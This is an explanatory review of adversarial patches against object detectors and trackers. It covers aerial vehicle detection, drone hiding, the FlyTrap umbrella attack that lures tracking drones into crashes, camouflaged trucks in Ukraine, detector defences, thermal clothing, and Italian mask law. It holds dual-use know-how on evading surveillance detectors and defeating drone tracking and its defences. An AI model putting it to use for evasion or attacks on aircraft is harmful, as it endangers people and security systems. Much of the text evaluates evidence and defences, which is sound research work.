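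The researchers optimised their patches against YOLOv2 using Thys and colleagues' method, with about 2,200 image tiles for training and 850 for testing. They rotated the patches through a full circle during training, and the finished patterns were mostly circular. The table shows average precision (AP) for aircraft, which is 100 without a patch. The large patches were a fifth of the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box, and the small ones were a tenth.

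| Patch | AP with random noise | AP with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One large patch on the aircraft | 52.6 | 5.6 |
| One small patch on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Two still smaller patches on the aircraft | 95.4 | 48.9 |
| One small, less colourful patch on the aircraft | 94.3 | 77.4 |
| One large patch beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The large patch lowered AP the most, but random noise of the same size caused about half of that drop. The small patch is better evidence that the pattern itself works, because noise had little effect at that size. Making the patch less colourful, and so less conspicuous, removed most of its effect. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) later tried to avoid this trade-off by matching the patch's colours to the surroundings without restricting its texture.

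Adhikari and colleagues never printed a patch, but Du, Chen and colleagues did in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They trained YOLOv3 to detect cars from above and printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 m for the cars' roofs. They also tried laying three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, on the ground around a car, which leaves the car unaltered. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m.

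They measured each attack by dividing the car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. On the street, the ratio for roof patches was between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. The ground strips were less effective, at 0.43 and 0.75. In the car park, the ratios for roof patches on three cars were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75.

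A lower score does not always hide a car. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch, a ratio of 0.51 lowers its score to 0.46, and a detector with a threshold of 0.4 would still report it. Du and colleagues also did not print a random pattern for comparison. In their digital car-park images, a random pattern lowered the scores by 51% on average, more than the printed patches did on two of the three cars. Some of the physical effect may therefore come from covering the roof with any pattern.

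### Placement and weather in the 2026 study

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) returned to this setup and added a third placement, with strips along the car's two sides only. Its physical results are figures cited from Du and colleagues' published work, so its new evidence is digital, and it comes from YOLOv3, an old detector.

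They compared patches optimised with and without simulated weather, including snow, rain, fog and changes in brightness. The table gives the AP for cars, which was 56.2 without a patch, and the average fall in the objectness score.

| Placement | AP, random pattern | AP, no weather in training | AP, weather in training | Score drop, no weather | Score drop, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 72.6% | 53.8% |
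| Three strips around the car | 27.3 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 85.5% | 79.4% |
| Strips on two sides | 39.7 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 67.4% | 66.5% |

Woo and Lee conclude that simulated weather does not help and may hinder the optimisation, because the score drop was smaller with it in every placement. Du and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from the same measure. But the patches trained with weather left a lower AP in all three placements, with or without weather added to the test images. Whether simulated weather helps therefore depends on which measure matters to the attacker, and AP is closer to the detector's final output.

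The strips around the car lowered the scores most in the digital images, but the roof patch did better in Du and colleagues' filmed tests. According to Woo and Lee, this is because ground strips work only while the car stays in the right position between them, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. They did not film the two-strip version.

### Why other printed tests failed

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. Most of them worked at RAND, an American research institute. They placed printed patches in desert scenes in California and hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). They ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on 22 video sequences and described the physical attacks as "entirely ineffective". Their evidence is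 limited because some of the evaluation was done by eye and none of the four detectors suited the site well.

Camera height may explain part of the disagreement, since Hartnett and colleagues' drone flew two to three times as high as Du and colleagues' cameras. The training images also differed. Du and colleagues optimised each patch on hundreds of photographs of the street or car park where they later tested it, while Hartnett and colleagues used public collections of aerial images and then filmed in a new place, with glare on the Jeep and dust behind it.

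Results from Shrestha and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows the exact scene has a much easier task than one who needs a decal that works anywhere. They optimised a separate patch for each of 24 simulated views of vehicles. Every patch defeated the segmentation model on its own view, erasing an average of 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. A single patch optimised for all vehicles, heights and positions erased 6.5%, or 3.0% when restricted to printable designs.

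The general-purpose decals had almost no effect on object detectors. The best result was 2.6 percentage points above a control decal of the same size, even though the optimisation had included one of the four detectors. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success came from the presence of a decal, whatever its pattern. A trial with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1% rate predicted in simulation. It showed only that the true rate was probably below 13.3%.

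A patch that does work may still reveal the vehicle. Van Etten trained 24 patches on the VisDrone dataset, and they lowered a vehicle detector's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector, trained to find the patches, scored 0.68. It missed two black-and-white patches almost completely, probably because they looked unlike the ten it had trained on. An operator who looks for patches therefore has an advantage until somebody uses patches in a different style.

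### Hiding the drone itself

Airports, prisons and armies use ground cameras to look for drones, and much less research covers patterns that hide drones from these cameras. The most direct treatment is Quaranta's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection* (2025). Quaranta began by applying published patches to drones and found that they had limited effect on new detectors. Repeating a patch across the drone's whole surface worked much better than using it once, as Hu, Huang and colleagues had found for clothing.

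Quaranta then wrote a program that optimises a small tile while repeating it across the drone, using full access to YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10. The resulting patterns weakened all three detectors. Their success rate rose with the confidence threshold, partly because a higher threshold makes hiding easier. The operator could lower the threshold in response, but would have to accept more false alarms from birds. The thesis provides little evidence about drones in flight, because it relies mainly on synthetic images and Quaranta describes the results of a live-video experiment without measuring them.

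A flying drone often appears too small on camera for a pattern on it to work. With a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, a drone 35 cm wide covers about 7 pixels at 50 m and about 3 at 100 m, which is too few to show a pattern. With a telephoto lens that has a 10-degree view, the drone covers about 38 pixels at 100 m and 8 at 500 m. A pattern therefore has a chance mainly when the operator zooms in, which is also when a person watching the screen can best recognise the drone.

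Motion blurs whatever detail remains in the printed pattern. A drone flying sideways at 15 m per second moves 50 cm during a 1/30-second exposure, more than its own width. Even at 1/500 of a second it moves 3 cm, or about three pixels through the telephoto lens at 100 m. Many small drones are also mostly thin arms and rotors, which leave little flat surface to print on. From below, the body is often a dark shape against a bright sky, and a printed pattern doesn't change its outline.

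A drone that fools the camera can still be detected, because counter-drone systems also use other sensors. Radar receives echoes from the body and spinning blades, radio receivers pick up signals between the drone and its pilot, and microphones pick up rotor noise. A colour pattern affects none of these. Each of these sensors has weaknesses, however. A drone on a preset route may send no radio signals, its radar echo can resemble a bird's, and traffic or wind can drown out its sound.

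*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, lists patches among the threats to the cameras in such systems. Its remedies include combining sensors, checking for consistency over time and keeping a human operator in charge of critical decisions. Even with combined sensors, a detector that reports nothing may lead operators to dismiss a real drone as a bird if they use the camera to confirm radar detections.

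### FlyTrap and drones that follow people

Some drones follow a chosen person automatically. Hobbyists use this feature to film themselves, and American police departments use it to track people, but stalkers can use it too. *FlyTrap*, which Xie, Fakih and colleagues presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026, describes an attack designed to pull such a drone closer.

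The user selects a person on the screen, and the software stores that part of the picture as a template. A tracking network finds the best match in each new frame and draws a box around it. Most such drones judge distance from the size of this box. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as having moved away, and the drone flies forward until the box returns to its original size.

The attacker opens an umbrella with a computed pattern towards the drone, and the tracker's box shrinks to a small area on the umbrella. If the new box is half as wide as the old one, the drone has to halve its distance to restore the box's size, for example from 12 m to 6 m. With a simple pattern the drone stops there, because the box stays on the same area. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a second pattern with nested detail. As the drone approaches, its camera resolves finer parts of the pattern,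 the box shrinks again, and the drone moves closer still.

They tested the idea on recorded video with four tracking networks, using a success rate averaged over many thresholds for box size and confidence. The nested pattern reached 53.6%, compared with 36.0% for an umbrella bearing a photograph of the tracked person. When both the person and the place were new, the nested pattern reached 34.0% and the photograph 12.6%.

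The researchers then built a drone of their own but, for safety, carried it by hand, moving it forward as the software would have done. The nested pattern brought it within half a metre in every trial with both networks they tested, while the simple pattern never did.

Xie and colleagues tested three drone products in ten real flights each. They counted the flights in which the drone came within 9 m, the range of a net gun; within 6 m, the range of a known attack on its cameras; or within half a metre, where the attacker could hit it with the umbrella.

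| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crash (within 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

With only ten flights, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. The two drones that crashed also started only 2 m away. Xie and colleagues suspect that these lighter models lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracking result.

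Only one of their umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, whose software they could not inspect. That umbrella's pattern resembles a standing person, so the trackers may have followed it partly because it looked like a small picture of a human. The published rates for these drones do not include flights with a printed photograph, which would help separate the effect of that resemblance from that of the computed pattern.

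The researchers tested three published defences that look for inconsistent tracking, and adapted the pattern to evade two of them, PercepGuard and VOGUES. PercepGuard checks whether the box moves as a pedestrian's would. Its alarm rate fell from 60.7% with the original pattern to 2.8% with the adapted one. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate detector and with the person's posture. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%, but an ordinary umbrella set it off in 66.3% of cases, so a drone that acted on the alarm would often stop for harmless umbrellas. Adapting the pattern only slightly reduced its effect. The third defence, VisionGuard, compares the tracking result with the drone's own motion, and the attack evaded it at every setting they tried.

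In a survey of 200 people in the United States, 5.9% found the pattern suspicious. Xie and colleagues notified both manufacturers before releasing the work. They argue that the method could protect people from stalkers and could also threaten police drones, though bringing down someone else's aircraft may be an offence in either case.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In early June 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with black-and-white stripes spread on social media. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reported the trend on 4 June, citing Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Ukraine was expanding its drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front at the time. According to TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones*, the white paint goes directly over the dark green base and covers even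 the wheels and tyres.

Experts suggest that the stripes may work because they are unfamiliar to detectors. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that military detectors learn colours, textures and other features from labelled pictures, so a paint scheme missing from those pictures would affect their performance. The people who train such systems also avoid letting them generalise too far, since a detector for military buses should not react to school buses. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone computed the stripes to target a particular detector.

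Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told the broadcaster that the paint may be more effective than many people realise, but that any one design would not work for long. Engineers can retrain the detector on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the other side can then change the design. Photographs already showed a truck with swirls instead of stripes.

The evidence that the paint works is weak. RFE/RL gives expert opinion and photographs, but no comparison of how often drones find or hit painted and plain trucks. Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian officer, told the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media that the paint would not prevent strikes in any way, but he speaks for one side in the war. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, says the effect depends on the sensors and algorithms, on whether the drone also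 has a thermal camera, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

How well stripes protect a truck also depends on how much of the search is automatic. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes, although AI may help at some stages. Reports on the American-made Hornet drone describe an operator choosing a target that software may have flagged. In that case, stripes could keep the software from flagging a truck, but they would make it stand out more than a plain green one to an operator watching the video.

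## How detectors are defended

Engineers can protect a detector by cleaning each image before the detector processes it, or by retraining the detector on images that contain attacks. Both approaches stop many published patches, which were optimised against unprotected detectors. They do much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In the strictest version, the attacker optimises the patch against the defence and the detector together, so the finished pattern gets past both. This requires a copy of the defence, which someone wearing a patch on the street rarely has. A vendor who sells the same product to many customers can't assume that attackers lack a copy.

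### Finding a patch and removing it

Segment and Complete, a method from 2022, uses a network trained on pictures with patches to mark the pixels that seem to belong to one. It then completes the marked area to a regular shape and blanks it out. This takes about 0.04 seconds per picture, but the network finds mainly the kinds of patch it trained on. Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, found that it located 37.8% of patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues, and 1.4% of those made with LAP, a method for natural-looking patches. In their test with a printed patch, Segment and Complete did not change the attack success rate.

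Their own defence, APEX, needs no training on patches. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector with a threshold of 0.1 and cut out every box. A hiding attack usually pushes a person's score below the normal threshold but not to zero, so a weak box often remains. The patch fills more of the cut-out than of the whole picture, which makes it easier to find.
2. Blur the cut-out and compare each small block with its neighbours. In an ordinary scene, the brightness of one block helps to predict the next, but a printed pattern disrupts this. A second map marks places where edges abruptly change direction or strength.
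3. Combine the two maps and keep the most suspicious 15% of pixels. Segment Anything, a general model that outlines the distinct regions in a picture, then supplies candidate regions. APEX treats a region as a patch if more than 70% of its area consists of suspicious pixels.
4. Widen the region slightly and fill it with an inpainting model, which continues the surrounding texture across the gap.

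On YOLOv3, APEX raised average precision (AP) from 38.5 to 90.2 against the patch of Thys and colleagues, while Segment and Complete reached 76.3. Against LAP, APEX raised AP from 15.7 to 76.8. The physical test is weaker evidence, because only two people wore the printed patch and it hid them less than 30% of the time even without a defence.

Wang and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks on APEX, which tried to remove the weak boxes, match the patch's statistics to its surroundings, or break up its edges. They report that AP dropped only slightly, but no one else's attack on APEX is available for comparison. APEX does not protect a person whose score falls below 0.1. It takes 7 to 9 seconds per picture on one professional graphics card and 1.2 seconds on eight, which is too slow for a single camera at one frame per second, so it suits stored pictures better than live video.

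Drones can carry only limited hardware. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud, 2024) describes a small network that treats a patch as an obstruction. The researchers covered vehicles in drone photographs with ordinary textures and trained the network to restore what was underneath. Across seven detectors, the success rate of adversarial patches fell from 84% to 59%, and processing took about 4% longer. Plain grey squares of the same size had a success rate of 53% without the defence, so much of the remaining damage probably comes from simply covering a small object. The researchers expect patches with unfamiliar textures to get past the defence. Their physical test used toy cars at 1:50 scale.

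### Filtering by contrast and scale

Computed patterns tend to have much stronger contrast than ordinary clothing, at several scales at once. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, use this to find them. Their filter converts the picture to grey and divides it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. For each block, it calculates

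$$h=\frac{b+d-a-c}{2},\quad v=\frac{c+d-a-b}{2},\quad g=\frac{a+d-b-c}{2},\quad F=\sqrt{h^2+v^2+g^2}$$

The numbers h, v and g measure contrast from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals, and F combines them. A block with brightness 0.9 and 0.5 in its top row and 0.6 and 0.5 in its bottom row has h = −0.25, v = −0.15 and g = 0.15, so F is about 0.33. The filter averages F over neighbouring blocks and marks every place where the average exceeds 0.17.

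The filter then replaces each block with a single value, halving the picture's width, and repeats the calculation to measure contrast over 4 and then 8 pixels. Finally, it blurs every marked area. At the coarser scales, this can blur away the whole outline of a distant person. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the detector on the original picture and on three versions filtered to different depths, and merge the boxes. On one graphics card, this raised the time per picture from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

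An attacker who knows the threshold can keep all the brightness values in a pattern within 0.17 of each other. No block inside the pattern can then have an F above 0.17, so the filter misses it. An ordinary Faster R-CNN with the filter reached an AP of 58.8 against this low-contrast attack, compared with 83.8 against an attacker who did not know about the filter. Patterns that cover a whole garment lowered AP further, to 15.9 for AdvTexture, the repeating cloth pattern, and 4.7 for AdvCaT, whose camouflage colours limit its contrast.

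### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, engineers attack the detector throughout its training, and it learns to detect objects despite the attacks:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the detector, θ its weights, x a training picture, y the correct boxes, and δ the attacker's change. The inner step searches for the change that maximizes the loss L, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Most research has used faint changes spread over the whole picture.

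*PBCAT*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, combines faint noise with patches during training. Half of the objects get no patch, so that the detector still learns to recognise ordinary ones. For each of the others, the program picks a random position inside the object's bounding box, divides a square there into 64 parts, and uses the gradient to find and attack the half that affect the loss most. The position is random because a detector could otherwise learn to find people by looking for the patch. The program uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the detector's weights, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of normal training.

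The table compares defences on Faster R-CNN by AP for people. The attacker had full knowledge of the defence in every case. The rows for the spectral filter are from Zhang and colleagues, whose results for an undefended detector nearly match those of Li and colleagues.

| Defence | No attack | Patch of Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
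| Segment and Complete | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi, which removes areas with unusually varied pixels | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Spectral filter | 96.3 | 58.8 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Training on faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Training on faint noise, plus spectral filter | 96.1 | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

The methods that look for patches provide almost no protection against whole garments. Training helps against both patches and garments, and combining it with the filter works best overall, because the filter forces the attacker to use low contrast and training on faint noise makes the detector resistant to low-contrast changes.

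Training on patches without the faint noise left AP at 35.4 against the patch of Thys and colleagues, no better than an undefended detector. Training on larger patches that imitate garments also helped little, possibly because they cover so much of a person that the detector has little left to learn from. The figure for AdvTexture is slightly uncertain because Li and colleagues give 60.2 in their main comparison and 63.3 in two other tables.

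The gains vary with the detector. On the transformer-based detector DN-DETR, PBCAT reached 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO. When Zhang and colleagues trained YOLOv8 on faint noise, it lost so much accuracy that they replaced part of its network. The modified version had an AP of 66.3 on unaltered Inria pictures, compared with 96.0 for Faster R-CNN after the same kind of training. Retraining also requires access to the detector's weights, which the buyer of a finished camera system may not have.

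Adversarial training works best against patterns that people already own. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on 192 video frames of people in AdvTexture clothes and 192 of people in AdvCaT clothes, whose patterns had all been computed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN. That detector had an AP of 0.2 on the AdvTexture frames and 5.9 on the AdvCaT frames. The version trained on faint noise had 99.0 and 100, even without the filter. To evade it, the makers of the clothes would have to compute new patterns on the retrained detector, and the wearers would have to buy them.

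### Blanking out parts of the picture to obtain a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can succeed on a given image. ObjectSeeker, published in 2023, gets its proof by blanking out large parts of the image. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image and makes two copies for each line, each with a different side blanked out. With 30 lines in each direction, an ordinary detector processes 120 copies as well as the original.

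ObjectSeeker runs the detector on the original picture and on copies of it, each with everything on one side of a line blanked out. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, the copy with that side blanked out contains none of the patch, so the detector's output for that copy is the same whatever the attacker prints. If the detector finds the wearer there, the attacker cannot remove the box from that output. ObjectSeeker then merges the boxes from the copies with those from the original, and discards a copy's box only if a box from the original covers most of it. To get rid of the copy's box, the attacker must therefore make the detector report something in almost the same place, which defeats the purpose of hiding.

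To certify an image, engineers have to check every position that a patch of the stated size could take. In a picture 416 pixels high, with lines about 13 pixels apart, a patch might cover the chest of a person 180 pixels tall, from 50 to 90 pixels below the top of the head. The nearest line below the patch leaves at least the lowest 76 pixels of the person visible, roughly the hips and legs. The nearest line above leaves at least the top 36, the head and perhaps the shoulders. The proof works only if the detector recognises a person from one of these parts. A patch beside the person is easier to handle, because a line can separate the two and leave the whole body visible. If a pattern runs from neck to ankles, every line that removes it leaves only the head or feet, so the proof will usually fail.

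The proof also assumes a fixed number of patches. If one patch could take 1,000 positions, two could take a million combinations, and a single line has to clear both patches. Li and colleagues describe certified methods as slow and limited to very small attacks. Wang and colleagues timed ObjectSeeker at 1.7 to 4.5 seconds per image, depending on the detector and dataset. ObjectSeeker does not protect against patches that change an object's label.

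ObjectSeeker's accuracy under attack is moderate. Against one patch from the transfer method T-SEA, it raised YOLOv3's AP from 32.2 to 69.2, while the best uncertified defence in the same test reached 87.4. Part of this gap may be due to how AP is scored, since ObjectSeeker may draw a box around only the wearer's legs, which AP counts as a miss. On ordinary pictures, the half-blank copies can add extra boxes around parts of people, which count as false alarms.

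### Adding a thermal camera

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces radiate, so a pattern that differs only in colour does not affect it. Attackers have responded with patterns that work in both visible-light and thermal images. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heating pad powered by a portable power bank. The outer layer of dye turns transparent at about 30 °C, revealing a printed pattern that starts to show after 30 seconds and is complete after 50. The pad's irregular outline appears as a warm shape in the thermal image.

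One attack first searches for the outline that best hides people from an infrared detector, and then optimises the colours inside it against a visible-light detector. In digital tests on YOLOv3, the pattern hid 54.4% of people in visible-light pictures and 85.4% in infrared ones. If the two detectors failed independently, both would miss about 46% of people, so an operator who raises the alarm when either camera finds someone would still detect more than half. This estimate is rough because the two results come from different photographs.

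Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in filmed tests in streets, rooms and a shopping centre. The shirt worked up to 30 m away and within 35 degrees of a frontal view. Beyond 30 m, the visible-light detector found the wearer, but the infrared one still did not. They optimised against two separate detectors, so the results are weak evidence about a system that merges the visible-light and infrared images before detecting people. Hot weather may also be a problem, since the heat would turn the dye clear without the pad.

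Heat spreads through cloth and blurs the edges of a warm shape. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing emissivity, which is how readily a surface gives off heat radiation at a given temperature. The patch is a 6 by 4 grid of panels. A voltage switches each panel between high and low emissivity, so it looks warm or cool to the camera while its temperature stays the same. The pattern is optimised to make the detector's internal representation of the person resemble that of the background. The wearer can switch patterns when the background changes, because one suited to a city street may fail in front of trees.

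A fixed pattern had an average success rate of 76.6% in physical tests, and switching between patterns raised it to as much as 91.6%. Chen and colleagues, who work mainly at China's National University of Defense Technology, present the method as protection for military equipment. It targets only infrared detectors, so an ordinary camera next to the thermal one could still detect the wearer.

### The 2025 benchmark

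Defence papers often test against different patches, at different sizes and positions, so their figures are hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* ran the same tests on 11 defences. The researchers computed 94 patches with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors, and pasted them onto people in Inria and COCO pictures to make 94,000 images. In the main comparison, the attackers had full access to the detector but did not take the defence into account. The table shows AP for people in hiding attacks, averaged over all detectors and patches and then in the worst case.

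| Defence | How it works | Average AP | Lowest AP | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | Generative model flags areas unlike ordinary pictures | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Segments areas that differ from their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | Separate detector trained to find patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.5 s |
| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt changes | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.8 s |
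| AD-YOLO | Detector trained to find patches | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 s |
| Segment and Complete | Segmentation network marks patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | Removes areas with unusually varied pixels | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Looks for overactive features in the network | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.4 s |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model locates and repairs patches | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s |

The researchers tested the two certified defences, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, separately and with limits on the number and size of patches. Neither did as well in those tests as PAD, NAPGuard or NutNet.

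Some earlier papers judged a defence by how accurately it located the patch, but the defence that does this best may not be the one that best stops the attack. The usual measure of accuracy is the number of correctly marked pixels divided by the number of pixels in the patch, the mark or both. If a patch has 100 pixels, a defence that marks 70 of them and nothing else scores 0.70 but leaves 30 in place. A defence that marks all 100 plus 60 pixels of background removes the whole patch but scores 0.63. In the benchmark, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, while NutNet was only average at this but left the lowest attack success rate. The researchers therefore recommend judging a defence by the AP of the attacked objects after it has run.

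Natural-looking patches were the hardest to remove. Segment and Complete changed AP by less than 0.2 points against two methods of making them, one based on a GAN and the other the diffusion method of Lin and colleagues. But these patches also did the least damage, with AP above 71 before any defence. After the defence, the patches that made people hardest to detect were mostly conspicuous ones, such as those from T-SEA, against which Segment and Complete reached an AP of only 48.8.

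Earlier work held that natural-looking patches are harder to defend against because they have less fine detail and blend in. In the benchmark, however, natural and conspicuous patches differed little in fine detail. The conspicuous patches were statistically similar to one another but not to the natural ones, so training a defence on conspicuous patches did not prepare it for natural ones. Retraining supports this explanation, since AP rose by an average of 15.1 points after the researchers retrained three defences on part of their dataset. Against a type of patch that was not in the training data, Segment and Complete rose from 4.2 to 71.3, but AD-YOLO rose only from 18.3 to 22.4.

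Adaptive attacks bypassed several of the defences. Segment and Complete was easy to evade. So was LGS, because an attacker can make the patch smoother. PAD held up well, and DIFFender did better than NutNet. The researchers attribute this to PAD's complex segmentation model and DIFFender's random steps, which make a useful gradient hard to calculate. This protection is fragile, since an attacker may find a workable approximation of the gradient. Zhang and colleagues, for example, attacked Jedi by calculating the gradient as if its cleaning step left the picture unchanged. The benchmark rates Jedi as relatively robust, because patches with less varied pixels are also weaker, but in the Faster R-CNN table it hardly worked against whole garments.

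Some defences lose more than others under adaptive attack. With NAPGuard, Faster R-CNN had an average AP of 85.8 in the benchmark's main comparison. Under the adaptive attack by Li and colleagues, the same detector and defence scored 47.0, less than ten points above the score with no defence. The two tests used different attacks, but a buyer who sees only the higher figure will expect too much.

The benchmark's physical test used 30 printed patches and 540 frames from a phone camera, at distances of 3 to 9 m. Most defences that did well on digital images also did well here. PAD was an exception because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture, which is what the attacker wants.

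### What operators can do without a new model

Dela Cruz and colleagues describe defences for surveillance systems as fragmented, and note that many improvements disappear when the camera, distance or type of pattern changes. They suggest several partial checks instead of one remedy, some of which only require operators to use existing equipment differently.

Tracking software can flag paths that end in the middle of a scene, since people usually leave the picture at its edge or through a door. Someone who switched on the heated T-shirt in front of a camera would leave such a path. Sites that pair visible and thermal cameras can also flag a person who appears in only one of the two pictures. Both checks will produce false alarms, because pillars and crowds also interrupt paths and each type of camera misses people the other finds.

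Using several cameras helps because a pattern is less effective at some angles and distances. If one camera were 1.6 m from the AdvTexture T-shirt and another were 7 m away, and their failures were independent, both would miss the wearer in about 21% of frames, compared with 79% for the nearer camera alone. In practice, some failures would coincide, so the true figure would probably be higher, but adding a camera at the side should reduce it. A second detector of a different design can help even with one camera, but only if the pattern does not transfer to that design, and it requires more computation.

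A human reviewer would spot most of these patterns at once but cannot watch everything. Suppose one person checks a still from each of 100 cameras every ten minutes. That is 600 stills an hour, or six seconds each with no breaks. Somebody in view for 30 seconds has a 5% chance of appearing in one. Sending the reviewer the detector's low-confidence boxes is more efficient. The operator can keep the normal threshold for alarms and add a lower one for review only. In tests by Wang and colleagues, YOLOv3 found 80.9% of the people in COCO pictures at a threshold of 0.1 and 68.0% at 0.15, so small changes in the threshold matter. A lower threshold also sends the reviewer more false detections, such as coat stands. The cameras must record continuously for this to work.

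## Wearing a pattern in public places

No general law in Italy, Germany, Britain, the United States or China appears to require people to be detectable by software, though people in all five countries must identify themselves to the police in certain situations. Several of these countries do restrict hiding one's identity, especially at demonstrations, under rules written for helmets, hoods and scarves.

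A jumper with a computed pattern can stop a person detector from reporting its wearer but leave the face bare, so anyone who sees the wearer, on the street or on a screen, can recognise them. Such a jumper can serve as a test case for each rule. No court appears to have ruled on clothing of this kind, so how each rule applies to it depends on the rule's wording and on how judges have treated masks and veils.

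### The legal opinion for Cap_able

The Italian knitwear label Cap_able commissioned a legal opinion on its garments from a Turin law firm. In *Legal Opinion on the Production, Marketing and Use of Knitted Garments*, Blengino, Perlo and Sacchetto (2023) conclude that making, selling and wearing the garments does not "at present" seem to conflict with any Italian or European provision. Their argument needs checking step by step because they wrote for a client that wanted to sell the clothes, and they cite no ruling on such clothing.

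Articles 495, 496 and 651 of the Italian Criminal Code concern people who refuse to give officials their personal details or give false ones. The lawyers stress that the duty to identify oneself arises when an official asks. Article 495-ter punishes anyone who alters their own or another person's body to avoid identification. The jumper does not fall under any of these articles, because the wearer can still answer an officer's question and cloth is not part of the body.

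Other countries also tie the duty to identify oneself to a request, so wearing a patterned jumper does not affect it. In *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court* (2004), the US Supreme Court allowed states to punish people who refuse to give their name when police stop them on reasonable suspicion. In England and Wales, people have no general duty to answer police, but they must give their name and address if a uniformed officer asks and has reason to believe they are behaving anti-socially. Chinese police may check identity cards in situations listed by law, after showing their own credentials.

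Whether mask laws cover such patterns is a harder question. Article 85 of Italy's 1931 public-security law bans appearing masked in a public place. Article 5 of Law 152/1975, passed during a period of terrorism, is much broader. Rizzo (2020), in *Covid e mascherine*, quotes it as banning helmets "or any other means" that make a person difficult to recognise, in public places and places open to the public, without a justified reason. The penalty is one to two years' detention and a fine of €1,000 to €2,000, rising to two to three years and €2,000 to €6,000 at demonstrations.

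Blengino and colleagues answer that people in Cap_able's knitwear remain clearly recognisable. This is convincing if "recognise" means recognition by a person, the only kind in ordinary police use in 1975. If a court also counted recognition by a machine, a 2008 ruling on the burqa suggests that the wearer would need a justified reason, such as privacy. In that ruling the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that the burqa is a traditional garment and not a mask. It added that Article 5 is meant to stop people using helmets and similar items to avoid recognition, which is not generally why women wear a burqa. People do wear a detection-evading jumper to avoid the camera's software, so the purpose test that protected the burqa would work against the jumper.

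Article 5 bans such items at demonstrations "in any case", even if the wearer has a good reason, except at sporting events that require them. Blengino and colleagues do not discuss this rule, although demonstrators are among the people most likely to want the clothes. A demonstrator's defence would depend only on the meaning of "recognise". Italian law forbids judges to extend an offence by analogy, which favours the wearer, but they may still read a word broadly within its possible meaning.

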